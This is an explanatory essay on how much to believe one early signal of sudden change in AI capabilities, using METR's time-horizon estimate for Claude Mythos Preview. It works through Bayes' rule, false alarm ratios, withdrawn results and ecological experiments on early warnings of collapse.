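# How much to believe a single early warning of sudden change in AI capabilities or risk

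## What a warning signal is and how to update on one

In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an estimate of the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. METR's estimate at a 50% success rate was "at least 16 hours". The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and quotes METR's caution that the figure was "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Some readers thought the result broke the trend, and the newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes a weekend of excited talk on X, some of it about AI "taking off". Other readers thought the result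 was noise. They had reason to, because on May 8 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it charts its estimates, saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A single result of this kind can be the first evidence of a sudden change in what AI systems can do or in the risks they pose. It can also be a mistake, or a correct figure that doesn't reflect any such change. Doctors and weather forecasters have long had to decide how much to believe one alarm, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

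### The terms

An indicator is a quantity that someone tracks over time, such as a benchmark score or a count of incidents. METR's time horizon is one. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calls the ECI a general "IQ" score for AI and reports a rule of thumb that, among the models in METR's sample, an increase of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success.

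A signal is one reading or report that somebody takes as evidence that an abrupt change has begun or is near. People can interpret the same signal very differently. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) likens METR's chart to a Rorschach test because techno-optimists cite it to claim that machines with most human skills are close, while people worried about AI safety cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. The chart measures neither the jobs that AI can displace nor the likelihood of an AI takeover.

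An abrupt change is a move in an indicator, over a stated period, that is much larger or faster than its past trend predicts. The definition depends on the trend because AI indicators normally rise quickly. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the frontier time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Doubling the record after seven months would therefore not be an abrupt change, however many hours the new record is.

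A trend break is a lasting change in an indicator's rate of growth, so it takes several readings to establish. METR noted in its original report of March 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. That remark rested on only six data points, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*. METR's new estimates in January 2026 did show much faster growth, so the hint held up, but finding out took most of a year and a larger set of tasks. An indicator can also jump once and then continue at its old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), the blogger Zvi grants that the public models alone can be read as showing a one-off jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that reading out.

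*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post that infers a break in the growth trend from Mythos Preview's ECI score, shows how much an estimate can depend on one data point. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 ECI points a year if the break falls at Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, but from 15.7 to 67.4 if it falls at Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends on a gain of about eight points in two months, which the writer estimated by eye from a graph and admitted might be inaccurate.

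### Three separate questions

News of a warning signal tends to combine three separate questions: whether the reading is correct, whether a correct reading means that a change is coming, and how soon the change would come.

A reading can be an artefact, produced by the measurement or the reporting rather than by the system measured. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a month before the Mythos result, Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration of recent months could be real or "just a statistical artifact". Better measurement can settle such doubts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying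 an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones and found that some capabilities still follow an exponential path. This secondhand report doesn't settle whether the trend broke, since growth with a shorter doubling time is also exponential.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus accepted METR's chart for the sake of argument and did not doubt that Mythos solved most of METR's tasks at the 50% level, but he objected to what people inferred from this. He argued that success half the time is a low bar, that the tasks are all software development, and that Mythos is close to trend on ECI, a broader measure. (The post about eight months of progress also used ECI scores and reached the opposite view.) Naam takes this objection further with company data. He estimates that AI models succeed 80% of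 the time on real tasks of around nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment of his own, 16 minutes at OpenAI, while METR's 80% chart has Mythos Preview at four hours. If Naam is right, the benchmark could jump without much change in the work that people care about.

Writers often leave the timing of a warning vague. A warning with no date can never turn out false, because the predicted change could always come later. Extrapolation supplies dates, but only by assuming that the latest pace will last. Marcus calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy", since a baby that doubles its weight in four months does not keep doubling until college. Fixing the period beforehand, such as "within the next quarter", lets anyone score the warning later.

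### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for changing a belief in the light of a signal is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Florida State University's *Forecast Verification* defines odds as a probability divided by its complement, p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In that form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Written out, with "change" for an abrupt change within the stated period:

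P(change | signal) / P(no change | signal) = [P(change) / P(no change)] × [P(signal | change) / P(signal | no change)]

Bayes' theorem gives P(change | signal) = P(signal | change) × P(change) / P(signal), and the same formula holds for "no change". Dividing the first equation by the second gives the odds of change given the signal. P(signal) cancels, so we don't need to know how common such signals are overall.

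The prior odds come from the base rate, which is how often abrupt changes occur in comparable periods. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the change is coming than if it is not. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged. People tend to overlook the denominator, which is how probable the signal would be if no change were coming.

Ordinary progress would have given Mythos a time horizon of roughly 17 to 19 hours. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Two months of progress would raise that to about 17 hours if time horizons double every four months, or about 19 if they double every three. In April, before METR had published its result, Sam Donahue (2026) predicted 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* by fitting time horizons to general capability scores across 19 models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*,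 which argued for a break, extrapolated to 87 hours, well above the top of METR's interval.

So "at least 16 hours" was close to what a reader who expected no new break should have predicted, and its likelihood ratio in favour of a break cannot have been far from 1. That prediction starts from Opus 4.6, however, which was itself above the earlier trend line, so it takes that rise for granted. Starting from the previous leader, GPT-5.2, partly avoids this problem. By Lee's account, GPT-5.2 came two months before Opus 4.6 and had half its figure, or about 6 hours. Four months of growth at the old seven-month doubling time would bring that to roughly 9 hours, which is still just inside METR's interval, so the measurement was too imprecise to exclude even the slow trend.

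### A thousand quarters

To illustrate the rule with counts, suppose that an abrupt change follows 50 of 1,000 quarters, a base rate of 5%. Suppose also that an alarm sounds in 80% of those 50 quarters and in 10% of the others. These numbers are invented. A real base rate for AI has to come from counting past abrupt changes.

| | Change follows | No change follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
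| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 40 are true, or about 30%. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, and the likelihood ratio is 80% over 10%, or 8. The posterior odds are therefore 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. The absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a change from 5% to about 1.2%, because a change follows only 10 of the 865 quarters without an alarm.

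Two numbers in this table could be called "the rate of false alarms". The false positive rate is the share of change-free periods in which an alarm sounds (95 of 950, or 10%). The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are not followed by a change (95 of 135, or about 70%). Someone who hears "10% false alarms" and concludes that an alarm is 90% reliable has confused the false positive rate with the false alarm ratio.

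Specialists also confuse the false alarm ratio, which is the fraction of forecast events that did not occur, with the false alarm rate, which is the National Weather Service's name for the false positive rate. The Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* cautions against this, but Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) used "false alarm rate" for the ratio, which they gave as 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003. A false positive rate of 0.76 would mean warnings on about three out of four days without a tornado. The team published a *Corrigendum* in 2009 with the subtitle "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?"

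The false positive rate depends only on the alarm and its threshold, while the false alarm ratio also depends on the base rate. If a change follows 200 of the 1,000 quarters, the same alarm gives 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, so two in three are right. If a change follows only 10 quarters, it gives 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about one in thirteen is right. An alarm that was usually right in a turbulent period can therefore be usually wrong in a calm one, even if the measurement is just as good.

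### Where to set the alarm

Most indicators are numbers, so somebody has to decide how far above trend a reading must be to count as an alarm. For AI, nobody sets this threshold formally, but editors and forecasters set it in practice when they choose which results to call alarming. Here is the invented example again with a looser and a stricter threshold.

| Threshold | Changes caught | Changes missed | False alarms | False positive rate | False alarm ratio | Likelihood ratio |
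|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 48 | 2 | 285 | 30% | 86% | 3.2 |
| Middle | 40 | 10 | 95 | 10% | 70% | 8 |
| Strict | 25 | 25 | 19 | 2% | 43% | 25 |

A strict alarm deserves more belief when it sounds (57% here, against 14% for the loose one), but it misses half of the changes. With the same indicator and data, no threshold improves both the belief an alarm deserves and the share of changes it catches, so a good score on one measure proves little. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* points out that a forecaster can lower the false alarm ratio by deliberately forecasting the event less often, at the risk of missing more events. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* describes how forecasting the event more often raises the share of events caught.

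The best threshold for issuing a warning depends on how harmful each kind of error is. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, uses the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of missing a rare event are so serious that deliberate over-warning may be justified despite many false alarms.

The table records only whether an alarm sounded, but a reader usually knows more than that. A reading just above the loose line and one far above the strict line both count as loose alarms, yet the second is much stronger evidence of a change, provided it is not an artefact. Anyone who has the actual number should judge how probable that number is with and without a change, and ignore the line.

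### Two mistakes with the base rate

Base rate neglect is judging a case by the specific evidence while ignoring how common such cases are. In the example, someone making this mistake hears that the alarm catches 80% of changes and concludes that an alarm means an 80% chance of a change, when the correct figure is 30%. They have confused the probability of the signal given a change with the probability of a change given the signal.

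People tend to ignore base rates once they have details about a particular case, and the habit is hard to break. In some experiments, students estimated the grade averages of hypothetical students. They tended to ignore the grade statistics they were given if they also had a personal description, even one with little relevance to school performance. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky attributed this to people judging by resemblance. That explanation would fit how people read AI charts rather well, since one point high above a trend line looks just like the beginning of a takeoff.

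The opposite mistake is to dismiss every signal because abrupt changes are rare. This can look like good judgement for a long time. In the 1,000 quarters, a person who dismisses every alarm misses all 50 changes, but still makes fewer errors than a person who believes every alarm, who makes 105 (95 false alarms and 10 missed changes).

The sceptic ignores the difference between a quarter with a 30% chance of sudden change and one with a 1.2% chance, a factor of about 25. Evidence can overcome a low base rate. A strict alarm, with a likelihood ratio of 25, raises the probability from the same 5% to 57%. A second alarm of the middle kind would raise the 30% to 77%, provided no shared data, method or informant could make both alarms wrong together.

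Both mistakes treat the base rate as fixed, when it applies only to a period about which nothing else is known. Suppose that one driver in a thousand is drunk and that a breathalyser never misses a drunk driver but wrongly flags 5% of sober ones. If the police stop a driver at random and the test is positive, the probability that the driver is drunk is only about 2%. If they stopped the car because it was swerving, the prior should be higher than one in a thousand. Similarly, the prior for a quarter in which other evidence already points to faster AI progress should be above 5%. But a forecaster who raises the prior because of that evidence cannot count it again as a signal.

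## Probability theory for signals that may be withdrawn

So far, we have applied Bayes' rule assuming that a reading above the threshold really happened. But people usually learn of a reading from a report, which can be wrong if, for example, test questions leaked into the training data or a scoring script had a bug. To allow for such errors, we need one more number, the probability of an artefact. All the probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrative.

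### A ceiling on any single report

Suppose that an abrupt change, if one is coming, produces a true reading far above trend with probability s. If no change is coming, chance produces such a reading with probability f. And if there is no true reading, an artefact produces an identical report with probability e, whether or not a change is coming. A report then appears with probability s + (1 − s)e if a change is coming and f + (1 − f)e if it isn't, so:

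likelihood ratio = [s + (1 − s)e] / [f + (1 − f)e]

The numerator is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. The denominator equals e + f(1 − e), so it cannot fall below e. The ratio therefore never exceeds 1/e, however good the underlying measurement is.

With s = 0.8, f = 0.01 and a prior of 5%, the artefact rate has a large effect:

| Artefact rate e | Likelihood ratio | Ceiling 1/e | Credence after the report | Credence at the ceiling |
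|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | none | 81% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 40 | 100 | 68% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 13.6 | 20 | 42% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 13% | 15% |

In 1,000 quarters with 50 changes, an artefact rate of 0.1 gives about 145 reports. About 95 of them are artefacts, almost all from quarters not followed by a change.

Once artefacts are this common, a stricter statistical test hardly helps. Cutting f from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the credence only from 28% to 30%, while halving e instead raises it to 42%. DNA evidence has the same weakness. If sample mix-ups cause a laboratory to report a false match once in a thousand tests, a match has a likelihood ratio of at most 1,000, even if only one person in a billion shares the profile.

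Because of the ceiling, an astonishing result can also deserve less belief than its size suggests. The further a reading is above trend, the less likely it is that chance produced it, so f shrinks. But a bug can produce an enormous score as easily as a modest one, so e need not shrink. If artefacts are more common when no change is coming than when one is, the rate when no change is coming sets the ceiling.

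### Survival as evidence

People tend to discover artefacts when they check a signal, so one that has been checked and not withdrawn deserves more belief than it did on the first day. Suppose that publishers withdraw 60% of misleading signals (those with no change coming) within two months, but only 5% of sound ones. A signal survives those two months with probability 0.95 if a change is coming and 0.40 if not. Survival therefore multiplies the odds of a change by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which raises the probability in the example from 28% to about 48%.

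This is slightly generous, because some misleading signals are correct readings produced by chance, and a checker would find nothing wrong with them. If publishers withdraw 60% of artefacts and 5% of all correct readings, the credence in a signal that has not been withdrawn rises to 45%.

The fact that a warning hasn't been withdrawn is evidence for it only if somebody could have found the error. If nobody outside a company can rerun its test, a bad result is nearly as likely as a good one to last two months without being withdrawn, and the odds should hardly change. Surviving for only part of that time is also weaker evidence. If withdrawals come at a steady rate over the two months, surviving the first month raises the probability from 28% to only about 38%.

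The reader also has to know that the signal has not been withdrawn, and news of withdrawals spreads poorly. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) models the spread of a false scientific claim and of its retraction. In the model, people can hear of the retraction only after hearing the claim, since a retraction means little to anyone who never heard the claim. The paper also notes that journals do not actively communicate retractions, some search engines fail to mark retracted papers, and scientists hesitate to publicise their own retractions. Someone who followed the Mythos result only through excited posts on X could easily have missed METR's notice about unreliable measurements. A reader who would hear of only half of all withdrawals, and has heard of none, should raise their probability from 28% to about 36%, not 48%. Checking the original source and finding no withdrawal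 would justify the rest of the increase.

### When a withdrawal should restore the prior

When a withdrawal cancels a signal and reveals nothing else, it is right to return to the credence one held before the signal, adjusted for any other evidence that has arrived since. *Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) defines a retraction as "verifying" when the choice of which observation to check does not depend on whether that observation or any other is true. After such a retraction, a Bayesian has the same belief as if the retracted observation had never been made.

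However, a withdrawal often reveals something else. If a laboratory reruns a faulty test properly and finds an ordinary score, the reader learns that there was no true reading above trend. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.01, such a result is about five times less probable if a change is coming than if it isn't, so credence should fall to about 1%, below the prior of 5%. If the corrected score is lower than first reported but still far above trend, it is a new signal with its own likelihood ratio, and credence should stay above the prior. If a company takes a result down for legal reasons unrelated to its accuracy, credence should not change.

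How people choose what to check also matters. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that if checkers select only bad observations for retraction, each retraction makes the remaining evidence more credible. Similarly, the host in the Monty Hall problem opens only doors that do not hide the prize, so the unchosen door that stays closed becomes more likely to hide it. Someone who believes the surviving signals more after such a retraction may be reasoning correctly, even if they look stubborn.

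A withdrawal can also change how much to believe the same source next time. If a reader concludes from it that the source's artefact rate is 0.2 rather than 0.1, the next report from that source should raise a 5% prior to about 18% instead of 28%. Concluding that abrupt changes themselves are less likely is a much bigger step. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a blog post about warnings that come to nothing, gives an example from the war in Ukraine. Under one theory, each new weapon that the West supplies carries a 2% chance of Russian nuclear use. Under a rival theory, the chance is zero. If a reader starts with equal confidence in both, three new weapons without a nuclear strike should lower confidence in the first theory from 50% to only 48.5%.

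Bold predictions should lose credibility much faster. In another of the post's examples, a reader thinks a dictatorship is almost impossible, but a pundit puts the chance at 90% per term of office. Giving the two views equal weight, the reader estimates 45%. After three terms without a dictatorship, that estimate should fall to 0.09%. If a warning that an old man will die this year proves wrong, the post's advice is to go back to the actuarial table, where the risk increases with age. AI is similar, according to the post, because the chance of it becoming powerful increases over time. A reader who returns to the prior after a warning is withdrawn should therefore check whether the prior has gone up.

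### The most striking of many indicators

The calculations so far assume that the reader chose the indicator beforehand. In practice, people follow many and talk about whichever has moved most. Suppose someone watches 20 independent indicators and calls a reading striking if noise alone would produce it 5% of the time. In a period without any change, the chance that at least one indicator gives a striking reading is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

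A warning is much weaker evidence if it could have come from any of 20 indicators than if it came from one the reader picked in advance. Suppose each indicator independently has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold when there has been no change, and a change would raise that chance to 80% for only one of them. If the reader picked that indicator in advance, a crossing has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16 and raises a 5% prior to 46%. If nobody knows which indicator the change would affect, and the reader hears only that at least one has crossed, the ratio is about 1.4, because this would happen 92% of the time with a change and 64% without. The same prior then rises to only 7%. A general acceleration of AI should push up most of the 20 indicators, so one high reading and 19 ordinary ones would be evidence against it.

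To keep the chance of any false crossing at 5%, each of the 20 indicators needs a stricter line, one that noise crosses only about 0.26% of the time. If several indicators share a source, such as the same set of test questions, the chance that at least one crosses falsely is usually lower than 64%, but a single fault can push several over the line together.

Selection also affects which results come out first, because teams rarely hurry to announce a score that was on trend. Suppose that 20 teams measure the same quantity, each with normally distributed noise of the same size. On average, the highest reading will be almost 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. If the team with that reading publishes first, the first published figure is likely to be too high even though no one made a mistake, and later figures will tend to be lower.

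### Why credence has no expected direction

A rational forecaster's credence cannot move in a predictable direction, even though published figures can. Forecasters who are sure they will believe something less next month already have a reason to believe it less today, so if they expect a published figure to come down, they should allow for that immediately.

In the earlier example, the forecaster's credence is 28% before the two months have passed. There is a 56% chance that the signal survives and credence rises to 48%, and a 44% chance that the publisher withdraws it. Withdrawal would multiply the odds by 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth, and lower credence to 3%. The average of the two possible credences, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current credence, and here it is 28%. Someone who plans to lower their credence after a withdrawal but not raise it after survival is breaking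 this rule, and their 28% was too high to begin with.

The rule applies to the average change in a forecast, so a move in one direction can still be much more likely than a move in the other. A forecaster who gives a disaster a 3% chance should expect that figure to fall to zero 97% of the time, as it effectively did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. The average change is still zero because the small chance of a rise to 100% offsets the large chance of a small fall.

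It also follows that a rational forecaster cannot keep changing their mind by large amounts without becoming more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a test. They measure movement by adding up the squares of all the changes in a credence p, and they measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian with a correct prior, whatever the source of information:

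expected sum of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

For the signal at 28%, both sides come to about 0.051. If the forecaster eventually learns the answer, final uncertainty is zero, so expected total movement equals the starting value of p(1 − p). Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the probability of getting two heads in two coin tosses, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is a tail, the probability falls to zero, and movement is 1/16. If it is a head, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100% on the second toss, and total movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so expected movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

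A reader might start with a 5% credence that an abrupt change will happen by a fixed date, jump to 28% at every alarm, and return to 5% at every withdrawal. Each round trip adds 0.11 to their movement (the sum of squared changes in credence), while a Bayesian who starts at 5% has an expected total of at most 0.0475. One round trip doesn't show that the reader is updating wrongly, because a Bayesian will sometimes make one. But movement cannot be negative, so a Bayesian's total exceeds 20 times its expected value at most 5% of the time. Nine round trips would pass that limit. This test requires a fixed date, because a credence about "the next quarter" refers to a new event every three months.

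Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Some people seem consistently more prone to this than others. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, or 1% excluding very small trades. The predictions of a website's baseball algorithm moved about 7% too little.

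The test is attractive for AI because it needs no judgement about what any piece of news should have meant, which people disagree about. In the simulations, though, it almost never detected a forecaster who reasoned correctly from a moderately wrong prior, and it doesn't identify the mistake behind an excess. One possible mistake is misjudging the strength of a signal. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A report from an error-prone source is a weaker signal than it looks, so I expect overreaction to be the more common mistake with AI news.

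### The continued influence effect

Psychologists have found that people often keep relying on information after accepting a correction to it, a pattern called the continued influence effect. In an early experiment (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), participants asked to explain how a fire started still drew on information that the experimenters had discredited. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not, on average, entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect was small (r = −0.05) and barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

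That average covers large differences. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when people attributed the misinformation to a credible source, saw it several times before the correction, or received the correction late. An AI result from a respected laboratory that circulates for weeks before anyone corrects it would meet all three conditions. Corrections work better when they come from the source of the error. In the model of how retractions spread, delayed retractions work better, presumably because more people know the claim by then and can pass on the news. That model concerns how many people the retraction reaches, so both findings about delay can be true. Researchers still dispute how well corrections work. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) answered critics of their meta-analysis, which had combined several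 kinds of correction study.

A weakness of many of these experiments is that the participants may have been behaving rationally. They could have doubted the correction, or reasonably taken it as a sign that the remaining evidence was good. Gonçalves and colleagues removed this ambiguity by using coloured balls. A computer put one "truth ball", equally likely to be blue or yellow, into a box with two blue and two yellow "noise balls". Participants saw the colour of two balls, each returned to the box after it was drawn, and after each draw stated the probability that the truth ball was yellow. In the next two periods they saw either another draw or a check that revealed whether a randomly chosen earlier draw was the truth ball or a noise ball. They played 32 rounds and earned more, on average, for accurate answers.

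A yellow draw has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Learning that the draw was noise should cancel it exactly, moving belief as far as a new blue draw would. New draws moved beliefs by 7.4 percentage points on average, but retractions moved them by 3.7 points less, or only about half as far. The result was similar on two recruitment platforms, in 2020 and in 2024.

Memory and politics can hardly explain this, since the earlier draws stayed on the screen and the colour of a ball has no political meaning. Gonçalves and colleagues think that retractions are harder to process because their meaning depends on earlier evidence. Participants took longer over them, and their answers were less accurate and more variable. They did better if the retraction concerned the latest draw, when they could go back to their previous answer. This suggests that anyone following AI news could benefit from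 writing down their credence before reading about a new signal.

Real signals also come with stories, and stories are harder to discard than numbers. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had rated a hypothetical company positively. Each participant saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short story that pointed the same way, and then learned whether the recommendation concerned this company or an unrelated one. Recommendations about an unrelated company should have had no effect, but they moved beliefs by about 1 percentage point when shown alone and by 4.2 points when shown with a story. The difference remained when participants knew from the start that the information was irrelevant, but it disappeared when the stories were neutral in tone. People were more confident after a false story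 than after a false recommendation alone, and about a third of the effect came from people who denied that the story had influenced them.

The opposite error is to forget what one believed before. In the experiments in *Fooling Yourself* (2026), some people who received an uninformative signal reset their belief to exactly 50%, even when their earlier evidence strongly favoured one side. Among people with strong earlier beliefs, resets were more frequent when the signals were part of a story than when they were draws from an urn, although most of those differences were not statistically significant. For a rare event, this could be a worse mistake than continued influence. A reader who starts with a prior of 5% and resets to 50% after a signal is withdrawn ends up with a higher credence than the signal justified while it stood.

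## Experiments on whether abrupt changes give advance notice

The alarm in the earlier examples sounded before 80% of abrupt changes, but that figure was invented. If real abrupt changes come without any sign, an alarm is no more likely before a change than at any other time, and its likelihood ratio is 1. Observation alone can hardly show whether there are signs, because abrupt changes are rare and nobody can rerun them. In an experiment, researchers can cause a collapse, repeat it, and keep an undisturbed copy for comparison. Ecologists have done this with yeast and with a lake. AI researchers save copies of neural networks during training and search them for signs of a jump that came later.

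### Critical slowing down

The best-understood kind of advance notice occurs in systems that return to a stable state after a disturbance, as a lake clears again after a storm. As conditions get worse, the pull back towards that state can weaken until, at a tipping point, it vanishes and the system shifts to a very different state. Near a broad class of tipping points, recovery from even small disturbances gets slower, as *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* explains. Ecologists call this critical slowing down.

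A simple model shows how this affects data. Let x be the system's distance from its stable state, k the rate at which it recovers, and σ the strength of the random shocks that keep pushing it away. Over a short time dt, x changes by

dx = −k x dt + σ dW

where dW is random noise. Without new shocks, a fraction exp(−kΔt) of a disturbance remains after a time Δt. The correlation between one reading and the next, called the lag-one autocorrelation, is therefore also exp(−kΔt). The variance comes from a balance: shocks add σ² to it per unit of time, while recovery removes 2k times the existing variance, so it settles at σ²/2k. A lower k raises both numbers. With a time step of 1:

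| Recovery rate k | Time to recover halfway | Variance | Lag-one autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5σ² | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | σ² | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 5σ² | 0.90 |

When k falls from 1 to 0.5, variance doubles and autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61. Stronger shocks would also raise the variance of an equally resilient system but leave its autocorrelation unchanged, which is a good reason to watch both. Ecologists expect the variance of phosphorus levels to rise before a lake turns murky with nutrients, and the autocorrelation of plant cover to rise before overgrazed land becomes desert.

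Measuring such a rise takes a lot of data. The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n readings is about √((1 − ρ²)/n). With 20 readings before the fall in k and 20 after it, the difference between 0.37 and 0.61 is smaller than its standard error. The difference reaches two standard errors with about 100 readings on each side. By comparison, Donahue's forecast of the Mythos time horizon was based on 19 models.

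### A yeast culture and a lake

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) tested the theory on replicate laboratory populations of budding yeast. The researchers first mapped the populations' stable states under different conditions, so they knew where the tipping point was. The populations were more vulnerable to disturbance closer to that point, and their density fluctuated more widely and for longer, as the theory predicts. MIT News described this as the first experimental validation of the theory. The theory is a reasonable explanation for the sudden changes that occur in the wild, but Jeff Gore, who led the work, said it is very hard to prove there.

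A later yeast experiment shows how difficult the measurement is even under good conditions. In *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, the researchers raised the yeast's mortality by diluting the culture more strongly. The population was stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600, and a fitted growth model put the tipping point at about 1,505. As the population got closer to that point, the signal-to-noise ratio fell and the researchers had to watch it for longer. Slow recovery is the warning, but it also means that each new reading adds less information. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* (Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves, 2023) still described a debate about whether anyone can extract these signals from biological experiments.

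In a much larger experiment, reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the manipulated lake more than a year before the transition was complete. That is an impressive lead for a whole ecosystem, but the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared, so someone hoping to prevent the change from starting would have had less warning, or none.

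The experimenters also knew what they were doing to the lake and what to look for. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, the method works only with intense and continuous monitoring of a lake's chemistry, physical properties and living things. Carpenter conceded that such monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. Results from ordinary monitoring have been less encouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded, as their title puts it, that *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

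### The fallacy of studying only collapsed systems

When experiments are impossible, researchers often test warning signals on records of past collapses, such as abrupt changes in the ancient climate. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that this method can make the signals look better than they are.

The fallacy is named after arguments like the one in the criminal case *People v. Collins*. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. The California Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. The mistake is a form of base rate neglect, because several innocent people in a city of millions might match.

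Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that tends to return to a healthy size but dies out if it falls below a threshold. They held all conditions constant, so nothing was driving the population towards a tipping point and there was nothing for a warning signal to detect. Even so, 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. For each one, they took the data up to just before the collapse, calculated variance and autocorrelation in a moving window, and used Kendall's τ to test whether the two were rising. (τ runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when later values tend to be higher.) Many of the collapsed populations had a much higher τ than identical populations that survived.

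This happens because a population far below its usual size normally grows back, so one that dies out must fall quickly, through a run of bad luck. That run produces a string of similar readings far from the average, which raises both variance and autocorrelation even though recovery has not slowed.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the signals were not right just because these populations later collapsed. At the time of the forecast a collapse was still unlikely, because the pull back to the healthy state was as strong as ever. Someone who looks back only at the populations that collapsed will find a warning before every collapse, but a forecaster watching live would see most such excursions end in recovery.

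They also tried fitting an explicit model of a system approaching a tipping point. This gave no false warnings for the 266 populations, presumably because it requires a more specific pattern than any rise in variance, though they cautioned that it could still have the same bias. Replication is a more reliable solution. Dai and colleagues avoided the bias by studying a full set of populations instead of picking out the ones that had collapsed.

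The same mistake is easy to make with technology. Someone could look only at technologies that took off, find that progress sped up shortly before each takeoff, and conclude that a speed-up predicts a takeoff. They couldn't estimate the false positive rate without also including technologies that sped up and then returned to their old pace.

### Changes that give no warning

Collapses that happen by chance have no gradual cause to detect. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings concluded that purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance.

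Other collapses have a gradual cause, but the usual warning signals don't show it. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found such "silent" catastrophes in relatively simple ecological models. A system with several parts can recover slowly from some disturbances and quickly from others. If only the balance between young and adult animals recovers slowly, for example, a count of all animals may look normal. Ecologists need to know the mathematics of the approaching tipping point in detail to choose which quantity to watch, and Boerlijst and colleagues point out that ecologists often learn it only after the collapse.

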